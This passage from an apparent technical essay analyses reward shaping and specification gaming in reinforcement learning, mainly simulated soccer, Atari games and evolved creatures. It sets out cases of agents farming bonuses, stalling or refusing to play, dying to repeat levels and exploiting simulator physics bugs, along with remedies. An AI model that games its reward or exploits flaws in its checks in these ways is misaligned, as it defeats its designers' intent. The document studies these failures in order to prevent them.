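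A game can have several equilibria, and the proof doesn't say which one the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route that pays 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and the pair earns 10 if the actions match and loses 10 if they don't. The researchers trained each version 100 times:

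- Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky route and match 72 per cent of the time.
- With a potential that favoured matching, they did so every time.
- With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never did, and settled on the safe route.
- With an ordinary bonus of 30 for mismatching, they learned to mismatch.

The agents scored 1 point per game below the best result with the misleading potential and 20 points below it with the misleading bonus. A mismatching bonus above 20 would have made mismatching the best choice. A potential of any size can't make mismatching the best choice, as long as it is handled correctly at the end of the game.

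The same researchers tried shaping in KeepAway, a small part of soccer in which one team, the keepers, tries to hold on to the ball inside a square while a smaller team, the takers, tries to win it. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) trained the takers. Without shaping, two takers needed an average of 4.8 seconds to win the ball from three keepers on a 20-by-20-metre pitch, already faster than earlier learned takers.

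The researchers then tried three kinds of hint. The first rewarded takers for spreading out, the second encouraged one taker to tackle and the rest to mark, and the third combined the two. The role hint, which was the second kind, attached potentials to actions as well as states, so a taker gained by switching to its suggested role and lost the same amount by switching back. The taker could still leave the role when the situation required it.

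On a pitch 50 metres square, takers with hints settled into stable play sooner than takers without them. With three takers against four keepers, the takers with hints also won the ball faster at the end of training. In the group's other KeepAway runs, the hints made no significant difference on the 20-metre pitch. With two takers on a 40-metre pitch, the teams with hints started out ahead, but the team without them had caught up after about two hours of training and was significantly better after eight.

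A poor potential mostly wastes training time for a single agent, but it can permanently lower a team's standard of play, because agents that have settled into a mediocre equilibrium have no individual reason to leave it. The takers were not farming the reward, since they were still trying to win the ball. But a designer who relies on the theorem should still train a team without the shaping and compare the results.

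### Paying once for each zone

A simpler protection is to give each bonus only once per episode, as Google Research Football does for its ten zones in the reward Kurach and colleagues call CHECKPOINT. Each zone's bonus is 0.1, so the bonuses can never add up to more than 1, the value of one goal.

Under the reward's second rule, a team that scores also receives any zone bonuses it hasn't yet collected. Without this rule, a team that scored from long range after reaching only three zones would earn 1.3, while a team that moved the ball through all ten zones would earn 2. Agents would have a reason to turn down good long shots. With the rule, both teams earn 2 before discounting.

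Any team that scores at least once in a match collects exactly 1 in zone bonuses, whatever route it takes. Apart from the effect of discounting, the bonuses therefore don't favour one style of play over another once a team is good enough to score in every match. They matter only to weaker teams that might not score at all and need the help.

The earlier comparison of this reward with a goals-only reward used the easiest built-in opponent. The next table gives the average goal difference per match against the two stronger ones. Zone bonuses can't inflate this measure because it counts only goals.

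| Algorithm and length of training | Medium, goals only | Medium, goals and zones | Hard, goals only | Hard, goals and zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million steps | −0.84 | 1.11 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 500 million steps | −0.36 | 5.54 | −0.47 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million steps | 2.01 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

The zones helped IMPALA most, taking it from narrow losses to wins by several goals, and helped Ape-X DQN much less. After only 20 million steps, however, IMPALA agents with the zone reward did worse than those without it, losing to the hard opponent by 2.24 goals instead of 1.38. The reason isn't clear. Kurach and colleagues tuned the learning settings separately for each reward and, for IMPALA, picked those that worked best after 500 million steps, so the early results may reflect the settings more than the zones.

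A one-time bonus is closely related to potential-based shaping. If the potential is 0.1 times the number of zones whose bonus the team has collected, each bonus is a rise in the potential, and the team can't earn more by looping because the count never falls. Unlike in potential-based shaping, the bonuses aren't subtracted at the end of the episode, so a team that reaches all ten zones and never scores still keeps a reward of 1.

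A one-time reward for reaching each new zone can distort the play of a weak team. Reaching a zone earns 0.1 and conceding a goal loses 1, so if a team doesn't expect to score, it gains by pushing forward even when this adds nearly 10 percentage points to its chance of conceding. The agent also may not be able to see which zones have already been rewarded. In these experiments its map of the pitch showed only the players and the ball, so two situations that looked identical could earn different rewards. This probably makes the value of a situation harder to learn, although the results suggest that agents can learn to play despite it.

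Another drawback is that, in a full match, ten bonuses cover roughly one good attack, after which the team learns from goals alone for the rest of the 3,000 steps. A designer could give more guidance by resetting the zones after each goal or each loss of possession. But resetting them after a loss of possession would bring farming back, because a team could give the ball away, win it back and collect the bonuses again.

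### Ranking goals above everything else

Pay-once bonuses limit how often each bonus pays. Another option is to limit what all the bonuses together can be worth. Andre and Teller did this for Darwin United, the team they bred by genetic programming for the 1998 RoboCup. Their scoring rule, or fitness function, has six elements, and they intended each one to outweigh all the less important ones combined. A lower score is better:

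| Element, from least to most important | Contribution to a player's score |
|---|---|
| Getting nearer to the ball | up to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | up to 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball away from its own half | up to 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | 0 if it does, 1 if it doesn't |
| Goals scored by the team | −1 each, down to −10 |
| Result of the match | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

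Early in evolution, no team can score, and the small fitness terms separate players who run to the ball from players who stand still. Once teams start scoring, goals and results far outweigh everything else. Andre and Teller wanted the small terms to stop mattering at that point so that they wouldn't dictate how the teams evolved to play.

The published numbers don't quite produce a strict ranking. A team that loses 11–10 scores 40 − 10 = 30 on the last two elements, the same as a team that draws 0–0. Such a match is unlikely, but it shows how easily a ranking built from weights can fail, and a designer should check the extreme cases by hand.

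The kicking term is particularly relevant to the vibrating robot. A player starts with 0.5 on this term before scaling. The value rises towards 1 if the player keeps passing up chances to kick, and falls towards 0 if it keeps kicking the ball at least a minimum distance, which Andre and Teller set just beyond kicking range. A player vibrating against the ball never sends it that far, so it would get no credit. That the rule would have stopped the vibrating robot is only an inference, and nothing shows that Andre and Teller wrote it for that reason.

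A player could still collect credit by kicking the ball just out of range, chasing it and kicking it again. But that is dribbling, a useful soccer skill, and the whole term is worth at most 0.01.

Andre and Teller combined the ranking with a series of increasingly difficult games. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players who stood still and kicked any ball that came near, and then against the 1997 RoboCup champions. Only teams that scored against the champions went on to play each other. A team that failed at any stage received the worst possible score for all the games it had missed. This saved computing time and prevented a team from doing well by perfecting an early exercise.

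Their paper doesn't report how Darwin United did at the tournament or compare the ranking with a simpler score, so the case for the design is only theoretical. The design also suits evolution better than reinforcement learning. Evolution only requires a ranking of teams over whole matches, and tiny differences are enough to break a tie. A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its policy according to the size of its rewards. If a goal is worth a thousand times as much as approaching the ball, random variation in goals may obscure the reward for approaching the ball after the first few lucky goals.

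Making a goal worth more than every smaller bonus also gives less protection when scoring is uncertain, because an agent maximises its average return. A 5 per cent chance of a goal worth 1 averages 0.05, which is less than a certain bonus of 0.1. An agent that rarely scores may therefore still learn to pursue the bonus instead of the goal.

In reinforcement learning, designers can apply this idea by capping the total that each bonus can earn in an episode and comparing that cap with the value of a goal. TiZero's possession reward needs no explicit cap because the length of the match limits its total to 0.3, which is less than the value of a goal. A bonus for every touch has no such limit if touches can prolong the episode. Making each touch worth less than a goal does not solve this, because repeated touches can still add up to more.

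### Fading the bonuses and tuning their weights

Designers can also use a farmable bonus early in training and remove it later. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete at tasks such as sumo wrestling and taking penalty kicks. At first the agents received frequent rewards for basic skills such as moving. The researchers gradually reduced (or "annealed") the weight of those rewards to zero and increased the weight of winning, so that for the rest of training the agents learned only from results.

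Annealing guarantees that the final reward is the intended one, whatever the bonus looked like, but the agent may not stop farming in time to learn from the intended reward. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.999, repeatedly touching the ball was the best policy as long as a touch was worth more than about 0.002. If the designer reduces the touch bonus from 0.01 to zero at a steady rate, farming remains the best policy, and the agent keeps practising it, for the first four-fifths of the fade.

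Once the bonus has faded to zero, an agent whose touches sometimes push the ball into the goal can build on those goals, but one that has learned to hold the ball still gets no reward and faces the same sparse reward that the shaping was meant to help with. A designer should therefore start the fade once the agent is scoring fairly often, not at a time fixed in advance. The Rocket League students who reduced the weight of everything except goals in later training used a version of this idea.

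Fading is also useful for hints that don't fit the potential form. A coach may be able to say "shoot from here" but not to score every state on the pitch. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) examined an earlier method that was supposed to turn any such advice into a potential learned during training. They found an error in its proof and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. When they corrected the error, good advice no longer made learning faster.

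Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start of training, then gradually reduces that bias to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. These were small tasks, such as crossing a grid and balancing a pole on a cart, and a soccer team has many more ways to get stuck.

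Potentials can still replace some bonuses that look unsuitable for them. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted intrinsic motivation rewards, which encourage an agent to explore, into a potential-based form. The conversion keeps the best policies unchanged, and in two small test environments it prevented the agent from settling on a poor policy.

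All these methods require the designer to choose the weights. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) instead used match results to adjust them in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. They used population-based training on agents that played two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator, with different weights on the shaping rewards for different agents. They periodically replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and made small random changes to the copies' reward weights. The agents progressed from moving at random to chasing the ball, and eventually showed some signs of cooperation. Liu's later work on humanoid players, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, also used population-based training.

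Each agent in such a population still learns from its own shaped reward and can farm it. But farming doesn't win matches, so an agent whose reward weights encourage it will tend to lose and be replaced. The designer no longer has to guess whether a touch should be worth 0.01 or 0.001, and the weights can change as the agents improve.

The main drawback is the computing power needed to train many agents and play enough matches to rank them reliably. The ranking is also relative. If every agent in the population farms the same bonus, their matches will be close and uneventful, and the least bad of them will win. Selection can only favour an agent that plays proper soccer once the population contains one. Good starting weights and occasional matches against opponents from outside the population therefore still matter.

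## Penalties, time limits and agents that avoid playing

A badly chosen penalty can make an agent avoid playing altogether, whereas a bad bonus may only make it focus on one small part of the game. If playing is likely to reduce the agent's reward and doing nothing carries no penalty, its best policy is to do nothing.

### When refusing to play pays

Suppose that winning pays 1, losing pays −1 and a match that never finishes pays 0. An agent that wins with probability p, and otherwise loses, has an expected return of

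p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above one half, so an agent that expects to win less than half its games does better to stall. Discounting doesn't move the threshold, because it shrinks wins and losses alike. It does give a losing agent a reason to delay: at a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away costs only 0.37. For other rewards, with W for a win, L for a loss and S for stalling, playing is worthwhile when

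p > (S − L) / (W − L)

Here p is the agent's chance of winning at its current skill level. A beginner loses nearly every game, so it does better by stalling, even if practice would eventually make it unbeatable. An agent that stalls gets no practice, so much stalling is a learning failure in which the agent settles for 0 when a better policy would earn close to 1.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the standard software for training agents on Atari games and warned that an agent could prolong the game Tennis forever by refusing to serve. The paper also compared its learning agents with simple fixed policies. In Tennis, doing nothing scored best, because avoiding the loss of a point is easier than winning one, which takes fairly elaborate behaviour.

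That policy hadn't learned anything, so the result confirms the incentive but not the common story that trained agents refuse to serve. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) supports the story better. It mentions in passing, in an argument about time limits, that agents effectively learn to do nothing in Tennis, for example by not serving, because random exploration brings much more negative reward than positive.

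Some agents never learn to avoid playing, even when that would raise their score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists Tennis scores of about −24 for an agent at every stage from 10 million to 200 million frames of training. Losing a set 6–0 without winning a point gives a score of −24, so this agent could have scored about 24 points higher by doing nothing. Agents that avoid playing and agents that keep losing have both failed to learn the game well, since a player who can beat the console's opponent earns a positive score.

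### When ending the episode pays

Designers often apply a small penalty at each step to discourage delay. They also end the episode when something goes wrong, such as the ball leaving the pitch or a robot falling over. This combination lets the agent avoid further penalties by causing one of these failures.

Take Hausknecht and Stone's empty-goal task, with its limit of 500 steps, and change the reward to 1 for a goal, minus a cost c for every step. Suppose the player can kick the ball out of play within 10 steps. If it tries to score, it either succeeds after 60 steps, with probability p, or keeps failing until time runs out. Without discounting, trying earns

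p(1 − 60c) − (1 − p) × 500c

and kicking the ball out earns −10c. Trying is better when p is above 490c / (1 + 440c).

| Cost per step | Return from kicking the ball out | Return from failing for 500 steps | Chance of scoring above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.001 | −0.05 | 5% |
| 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.50 | 34% |
| 0.01 | −0.10 | −5.00 | 91% |

With a penalty of 0.01, a player has to score in 91 per cent of its attempts before trying to score earns more reward than kicking the ball out. A beginner will therefore learn to kick it out. This is a learning failure if a trained player could score almost every time. But if the task also has a goalkeeper good enough that no player can score that often, kicking the ball out is the best policy available and the agent is reward hacking.

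The obvious repair is to penalise the player for putting the ball out. With a step cost of 0.01, a penalty of 5 is enough to make kicking the ball out worse than playing the whole episode without scoring. A larger penalty can discourage shooting, because shots that miss also go out. Suppose the player shoots once, after 60 steps, and either scores or misses wide. With a penalty of 5, shooting is better than standing still if more than 10 per cent of shots go in. With a penalty of 10, more than 51 per cent must go in, so a mediocre shooter does best by leaving the ball alone.

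A safer fix is to add the time penalty for all remaining steps when the ball goes out. Kicking it out after 10 steps then brings a total penalty of 0.10 + 4.90 = 5.00, the same as playing all 500 steps without scoring, so any chance of a goal makes trying worthwhile. For this to work well, the agent needs to observe the time remaining, or the penalty for the same mistake will seem to change each time.

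The arithmetic is similar for a robot whose episode ends when it falls. If penalties for energy use and other things average 0.02 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying upright forever gives a total discounted penalty of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. If the expected reward from playing is zero, the penalty for falling must be greater than 2, or the best policy is to fall immediately. Rewarding the robot for each step it stays upright removes this incentive, but can produce a humanoid that stands upright and never scores.

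Designers who reward survival can keep the reward small to limit how much an agent gains by stalling. *VS-Bench* (2025) tests vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on Pong. Many of the models can't win a single point against the built-in opponent, so the benchmark also gives credit for the number of steps survived. It weights points at 0.9 and survival at 0.1, so a model can't score well just by prolonging rallies.

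### Dying to repeat a level

An agent can also earn more points by losing a life. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that deliberately dies at a precise moment on Level 1 so that it repeats part of the level. It earns more points there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

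*Specification Gaming Examples* says the agent kills itself to avoid losing in Level 2. This is a little misleading, because the benefit of dying is the extra points on Level 1. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than similar policies but lower than the best one. By that account it is a learning failure, even though dying does raise the score of an agent that hasn't yet learned Level 2.

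One remedy, used in training several well-known Atari agents, is to end each episode at the first lost life. The agent then gains nothing from repeating a level after a death, because later rewards don't count. Toromanoff and colleagues object that this gives the agent game-specific knowledge, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) raises the same objection. The objection concerns fair comparison between algorithms, which matters less to a designer who only wants a good player. But in a game with a penalty for each step, ending the episode at a death would make dying another way to avoid further penalties.

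A heavy penalty does not always stop an agent from doing what it penalises. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues declared the area near the bottom of the screen off limits and penalised the agent for entering it by more than it could gain in a whole episode, but the agent never quite stopped entering. According to them, an agent that has avoided the area for a long time forgets how bad it is and has to learn again. In a related test, attempts to enter stopped completely only when the researchers turned off both further learning and the randomness in the agent's choices.

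### Pausing Tetris and passing in Go

A pause button lets a program stall in a game that would otherwise force it to move. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games. PlayFun infers an objective from a recording of a person playing by finding values in the console's memory that tend to rise. It then searches for button presses that make those values rise further. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly and cleared no lines. It paused just before the piece that would have ended the game and never resumed.

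PlayFun searches for moves rather than training a policy on a reward, so this is specification gaming but not reward hacking. Pausing was probably the best option left by then. Its earlier play was poor even by its own objective, since clearing lines would have raised the score. Murphy suspects that the few points for placing each piece led the program to stack pieces as fast as possible.

Removing the pause button would stop PlayFun from stalling, but pausing can also help it. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when its position looked bad, until its search happened to find a good sequence of moves. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thinks the program may score a paused game as modest progress because values such as the position in the music keep rising, but he was reluctant to simply ban the button.

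The evidence for endless passing in Go is much weaker. *Specification Gaming Examples* has one line on a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. It cites Chew's (2018) talk, *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go*, but the text of the slides never mentions passing. The program's documentation, Gorgonia's *A reimplementation of AlphaGo in Go (specifically AlphaZero)*, includes a setting called "DontPreferPass" in its tic-tac-toe example. This setting hints at a problem with unwanted passes but doesn't describe one.

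Under the usual rules of Go, two passes in a row end the game and the players score the board. White normally gets bonus points for moving second, so if both players pass from the start, White wins and Black would have done better to play. Endless passing therefore can't be the best policy for both sides unless the program lacked one of these rules. The case was either a learning failure or a gap in the simulated rules, and the written record isn't enough to tell which.

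### A tennis player that mostly defends

An agent that can't refuse to play can still avoid risk. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, trained an agent in a tennis simulation where each shot has some chance of winning the point, losing it or continuing the rally. An early version of the reward subtracted 5 for losing a point. If winning a point added 1, as it did later, the agent would have had to win five points in six to break even. It learned to use defensive block returns 87 per cent of the time.

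Mohan cut the penalty to 1, added bonuses for attacking play and gave a reward of 0.05 for every shot that kept a rally going. Mohan reports that these changes produced a balanced mix of shots, but the paper's statistics for the final agent contradict this. The agent blocked 93 to 95 per cent of returns, while Mohan puts the figure for professionals at about 20 to 30 per cent. It played defensive lobs on 60 to 63 per cent of its rally shots, compared with Mohan's figure of about 5 to 15 per cent for professionals.

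The simulator's published probabilities partly explain this. Before adjustments for factors such as fatigue, a lob wins the point 6 per cent of the time and loses it 5 per cent of the time. For an aggressive groundstroke, the figures are 16 and 15 per cent. A player who only lobs therefore wins 6/11, or 55 per cent, of rallies, and one who only attacks wins 16/31, or 52 per cent.

Lobbing also makes rallies longer, which earns more of the 0.05 rewards. Without discounting, the main rewards for a rally total about 0.60 for a player who only lobs and 0.47 for one who only attacks. If the 0.05 rewards are removed, the totals are 0.20 and 0.36, and attacking is better. Mohan introduced the 0.05 reward partly to stop passive play, but it may have helped to sustain it. These totals don't prove that lobbing was optimal, because discounting favours short points that let the next one start sooner.

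The final agent won 98 to 100 per cent of its test matches, so it was not avoiding play. Its style counts as specification gaming only if the designer wanted realistic tennis as well as wins. Mohan, who has coaching in mind, wanted both.

### Clocks and cut-offs

A time limit alone doesn't discourage stalling. Bellemare and colleagues stopped each Atari episode after five minutes, but an agent that never serves in Tennis still scores 0 when the episode ends. Toromanoff and colleagues say that agents learn to do nothing despite such limits, and they favor removing the limits because scores in easy games mostly reflect the time allowed. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* defends a 30-minute limit because in some games, such as Kangaroo, an agent can go round in circles forever.

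Toromanoff and colleagues propose ending an episode after five minutes without reward, mainly to escape bugs that freeze a game. This resembles the shot clock in basketball, except that when a shot clock runs out, the other team gets the ball. An agent has an incentive to stall unless the penalty for running out of time is as large as the penalty for losing the point.

Even a time limit with a heavy penalty fails if the agent can easily reset the clock. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent in the Atari game Elevator Action that stays on the first floor and repeatedly kills the first enemy for a small reward. Each kill would restart a clock that measures time without reward, just as each touch restarted the timeout for the Rocket League cars. Andre and Teller's penalty for players who never move is even easier to avoid, since a player needs only one turn and one short run per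 match.

Mohan found that full matches could take 800 to 1,500 steps and cut them off at 750, with a small penalty for not finishing. If a match is cut off, the player ahead on sets wins, with ties broken by games and then points. This stops a losing player from getting a draw but gives a player who is ahead a reason to waste time.

It also matters how the learning algorithm treats the cut-off. Mohan's agent learns by moving its estimate of an action's value towards

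r + γ(1 − d)Q

where r is the reward just received, Q is the estimated value of the best next action, and d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 if it hasn't. Setting d to 1 wipes out everything that might have come later. This is right for a final whistle. If the cut-off exists only to save computing time, the designer can treat it as truncation, which means leaving d at 0 so that the agent values the last state as if play continued.

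Consider a player who stands still at a cost of 0.01 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the cut-off counts as an ending, standing still with ten steps left costs about 0.10. With truncation it costs 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 whatever the clock shows, so waiting for the cut-off is no longer a way out. (A shaping potential should then keep its usual value at the cut-off, and drop to zero only at a true ending.)

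Treating a time limit as truncation doesn't help when stalling carries no penalty, because a reward of 0 per step adds up to 0 however long the agent stalls. It is also wrong when the time limit is part of the sport's rules, because a team leading 1–0 with a minute left should play as if the match is about to end.

### Making draws less attractive

Designers can also lower the reward for a draw, as Andre and Teller did with their 10, 30 and 40 points for a win, a draw and a loss, where lower is better. Turning a draw into a win gains 20 points, while turning a loss into a draw gains only 10. A team that gives up a certain draw to play for a win, and otherwise loses, scores on average

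10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

which is better than 30 if p is above one third. With a draw at the midpoint of 25, p would have to be above one half. Subtracting each score from 40 and dividing by 10 gives 3, 1 and 0, the points that soccer leagues award for a win, a draw and a loss.

A draw value of one third is still far too high for a beginner. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1, an agent that wins a tenth of its games and loses the rest will prefer a draw unless the reward for drawing is below −0.8, nearly as bad as a loss.

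Making a draw worth less than half a win also means that the two sides' rewards no longer add up to a fixed total. Under league scoring, a match with a winner gives out 3 points in total and a draw only 2. Two copies of an agent that train against each other average 1.5 points per match if every match has a winner and 1 point if they always draw, so they could gain by leaving both goals unguarded. The low reward also discourages a weaker team from defending for a draw against a stronger one, which is often a sensible strategy.

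### Starting against weak opponents

The remaining option is to raise p, the agent's chance of winning. Mohan's simulated opponents have an adjustable skill level. Agents that trained against skill 0.50 from the start were winning only 15 per cent of matches after 1,500 episodes. When Mohan instead started training at skill 0.40 and raised the level in steps to 0.50, the agent won 99 per cent of its matches in the last phase. Mohan gives the agent's chance of winning at skill 0.40 as 60 per cent, which is above the one-half threshold, so playing was worth more than stalling from the beginning.

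Each increase in difficulty lowers p again, and stalling becomes attractive if p drops below one half before the agent adapts. An agent can also learn habits that work only against weak opponents. Mohan's agent won 98 per cent of matches against opponents at skill 0.55, a higher level than any it had trained against. But all its opponents were the same model at different skill settings, and a player with a different style would be a harder test.

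## Exploiting the simulated body and the game software

A simulated player can cheat even when the designer has chosen sensible bonuses and penalties, because the simulator also affects which behaviour earns reward. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for kicking a ball as far as possible, but the simulator lets one leg pass through the other. If kicking through the other leg sends the ball further, the reward favours a kick that no physical robot could make.

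Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a wrong assumption, not the bug. The designer assumes that legs are solid, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. Designers may be wrong about what a measurement captures, how the physics engine calculates forces and collisions, or how the surrounding program runs the match. Krakovna and colleagues expect more of these mistakes as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

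### Falling over instead of running

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, evolving their bodies together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sims scored creatures on their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some turned a somersault to keep moving.

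A rough calculation shows why taller creatures scored better. When a rigid pole topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height. Over ten seconds, a pole h metres tall therefore averages h/20 metres per second, so a 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second without using any joints. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began, so that its initial height no longer raised its score.

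The same trick appeared decades later in reinforcement learning. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, an agent that could modify its own body (Ha, 2018) grew extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward.

Peter Krčah encountered two exploits in a row when he bred simulated creatures for jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krčah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. But some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times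 better, and Krčah only found out why by watching them.

A safer measure would track the height of whichever part of the body is lowest at each moment and score the maximum. A tower always has its base on the ground, and an upside-down creature has its head there, so neither would score anything. A creature could still gain by tucking up its legs in mid-air, but human high jumpers do something similar.

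Lehman and colleagues collected these stories from the researchers involved, and Sims and Krčah are among the co-authors, so the stories are better supported than the one about the vibrating soccer robot. Like Krakovna's list, however, they are a selection, 32 from 90 submissions, so we can't use them to estimate how often such exploits occur.

It is harder to say whether the runners in the 2017 Learning to Run contest were gaming their reward. Entrants trained a simulated skeleton with muscles, and *Specification Gaming Examples* lists hopping, "pigeon jumps" and diving among the gaits that raised its reward. Hopping is a legitimate way to cover ground quickly, so it is a hack only if the designers wanted the model to run like a person. Diving looks more suspicious, because a runner can gain distance that way only once and loses the least by doing it just before the episode ends.

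A height reward can also fail without being exploited. Silva (2019), in *Humanoid Low-Level Skills using Machine Learning for RoboCup*, tried to train a neural network to make a fallen soccer robot stand up, rewarding the robot's height at every step. The robot settled into stable positions such as sitting. Standing would have earned more reward, so this was a learning failure. Silva then penalised every step that didn't exceed the greatest height so far, but the robot still hadn't learned to stand after tens of millions of steps.

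### Free energy from the physics engine

Sims warned that any bugs in the simulated physics "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", as quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming.

One such bug affected swimming. A physics engine advances time in small steps, and Sims's engine at first used the simplest method, the Euler method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant throughout each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when a body part moved fast. Some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

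The error is easy to calculate for a part that swings back and forth on a spring. Let x be its position, v its speed, Δt the length of a step and ω the rate of swinging (2π times the number of swings per second). The Euler method calculates

x′ = x + vΔt  and  v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

new energy = (1 + ω²Δt²) × old energy

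The simulated spring gains energy on every step, whereas a real one would keep the same amount. The table shows the part's energy after one second as a multiple of its original energy.

| Swings per second | Steps of 1 millisecond | Steps of 0.5 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 51 | 7.2 |

A slow stroke gains almost no energy, while a fast twitch multiplies its energy fifty-fold. These figures don't apply directly to Sims's creatures, which also had muscles and water resistance, but they show why twitching could score so much higher than swimming.

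Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way. After Sims patched these bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

In later work on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures shrank to a few cells, and their lowest cells then sank into the floor between steps. The engine corrected this by pushing them back up, and the creatures used the push to vibrate across the ground.

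With a time step of Δt, a part moving down at speed v can sink as far as vΔt into the ground before the engine detects the contact. If the engine pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, it can add as much as ½k(vΔt)² of energy, so doubling the time step can quadruple the energy added. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum size for creatures and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

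*Specification Gaming Examples* lists several similar cases. A simulated walker pushed one leg inside the other and used the resulting forces to slide along the ground. An agent rewarded for the forward speed of Half Cheetah, a standard simulated runner, triggered an overflow error, which occurs when a number grows too large for the computer to store.

The list also describes a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published in 2019, in which agents could move boxes and ramps. Seekers climbed onto a box, grabbed it and "surfed" to where the hiders were. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, with nothing pushing back, so the force carried both agent and box. A person standing on a box can't drag it along, because pulling on the box pushes the person the other way. Seekers also launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders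 exploited the contact physics to get the ramps out of the play area.

In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly unless the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area. They could do this without exploiting faulty physics because the arena had no effective boundary and, without the penalty, the reward did not discourage leaving.

### RoboCup's rule against self-collisions

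Impossible movements became so common in RoboCup's 3D simulation league that the organisers wrote a rule against them. MacAlpine, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *UT Austin Villa* that the league's physics engine could detect a robot's limbs colliding with its own body. The simulator deliberately ignored these collisions because processing so many of them often made it crash. A robot could therefore swing its kicking leg through its other leg.

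MacAlpine and colleagues' team, the league's champions, learned kicks and other skills by optimising a series of poses. A program tried many combinations of joint angles and favoured those that, for example, sent the ball further. Many of the learned skills contained self-collisions, which MacAlpine and colleagues call inadvertent because the score did not penalise them. Silva, who worked with the rival team FC Portugal, says outright that many teams took advantage of self-collisions to kick harder and move faster.

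RoboCup (2019) introduced a self-collision foul in that year's rules and blamed the lack of a collision check for "lots of unnatural movements" in previous years. It didn't specify whether these movements were learned or programmed. MacAlpine and colleagues' account shows that at least some were learned, but FC Portugal's old way of getting up, which passed the robot's arms through its legs, seems to have been tuned by hand.

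The foul applies when two parts of a robot overlap by more than 0.04 metres. (Silva gives the tolerance as 4 millimetres, but MacAlpine and colleagues give the same figure as the rules.) The simulator then freezes the joints involved for one second and gives the robot two more seconds to untangle itself before it can be penalised again. Four centimetres is generous for a robot 57 centimetres tall, and Silva expected the foul to catch only very unnatural behaviour.

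MacAlpine and colleagues played thousands of matches to find which of their skills broke the new rule. Over 6,000 matches, one player collided with itself 1,363 times while getting up from its front. The team repaired 35 skills, and its average fell from 10.5 self-collisions per match to 0.14.

The repairs also showed which collisions had been useful. About half of the offending kicks involved an arm, which the team could move out of the way by hand without changing the kick. Those collisions had not helped and occurred only because nothing penalized them. When a kick passed one leg through the other, moving the legs changed how well it worked, so the team had to learn the kick again with a large penalty for self-collisions.

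Under the new rule, the old skills made the team much weaker. In 1,000 matches against each of six rivals, a version of the team that still used them had an average goal difference 0.6 to 3.2 goals worse than the repaired version's.

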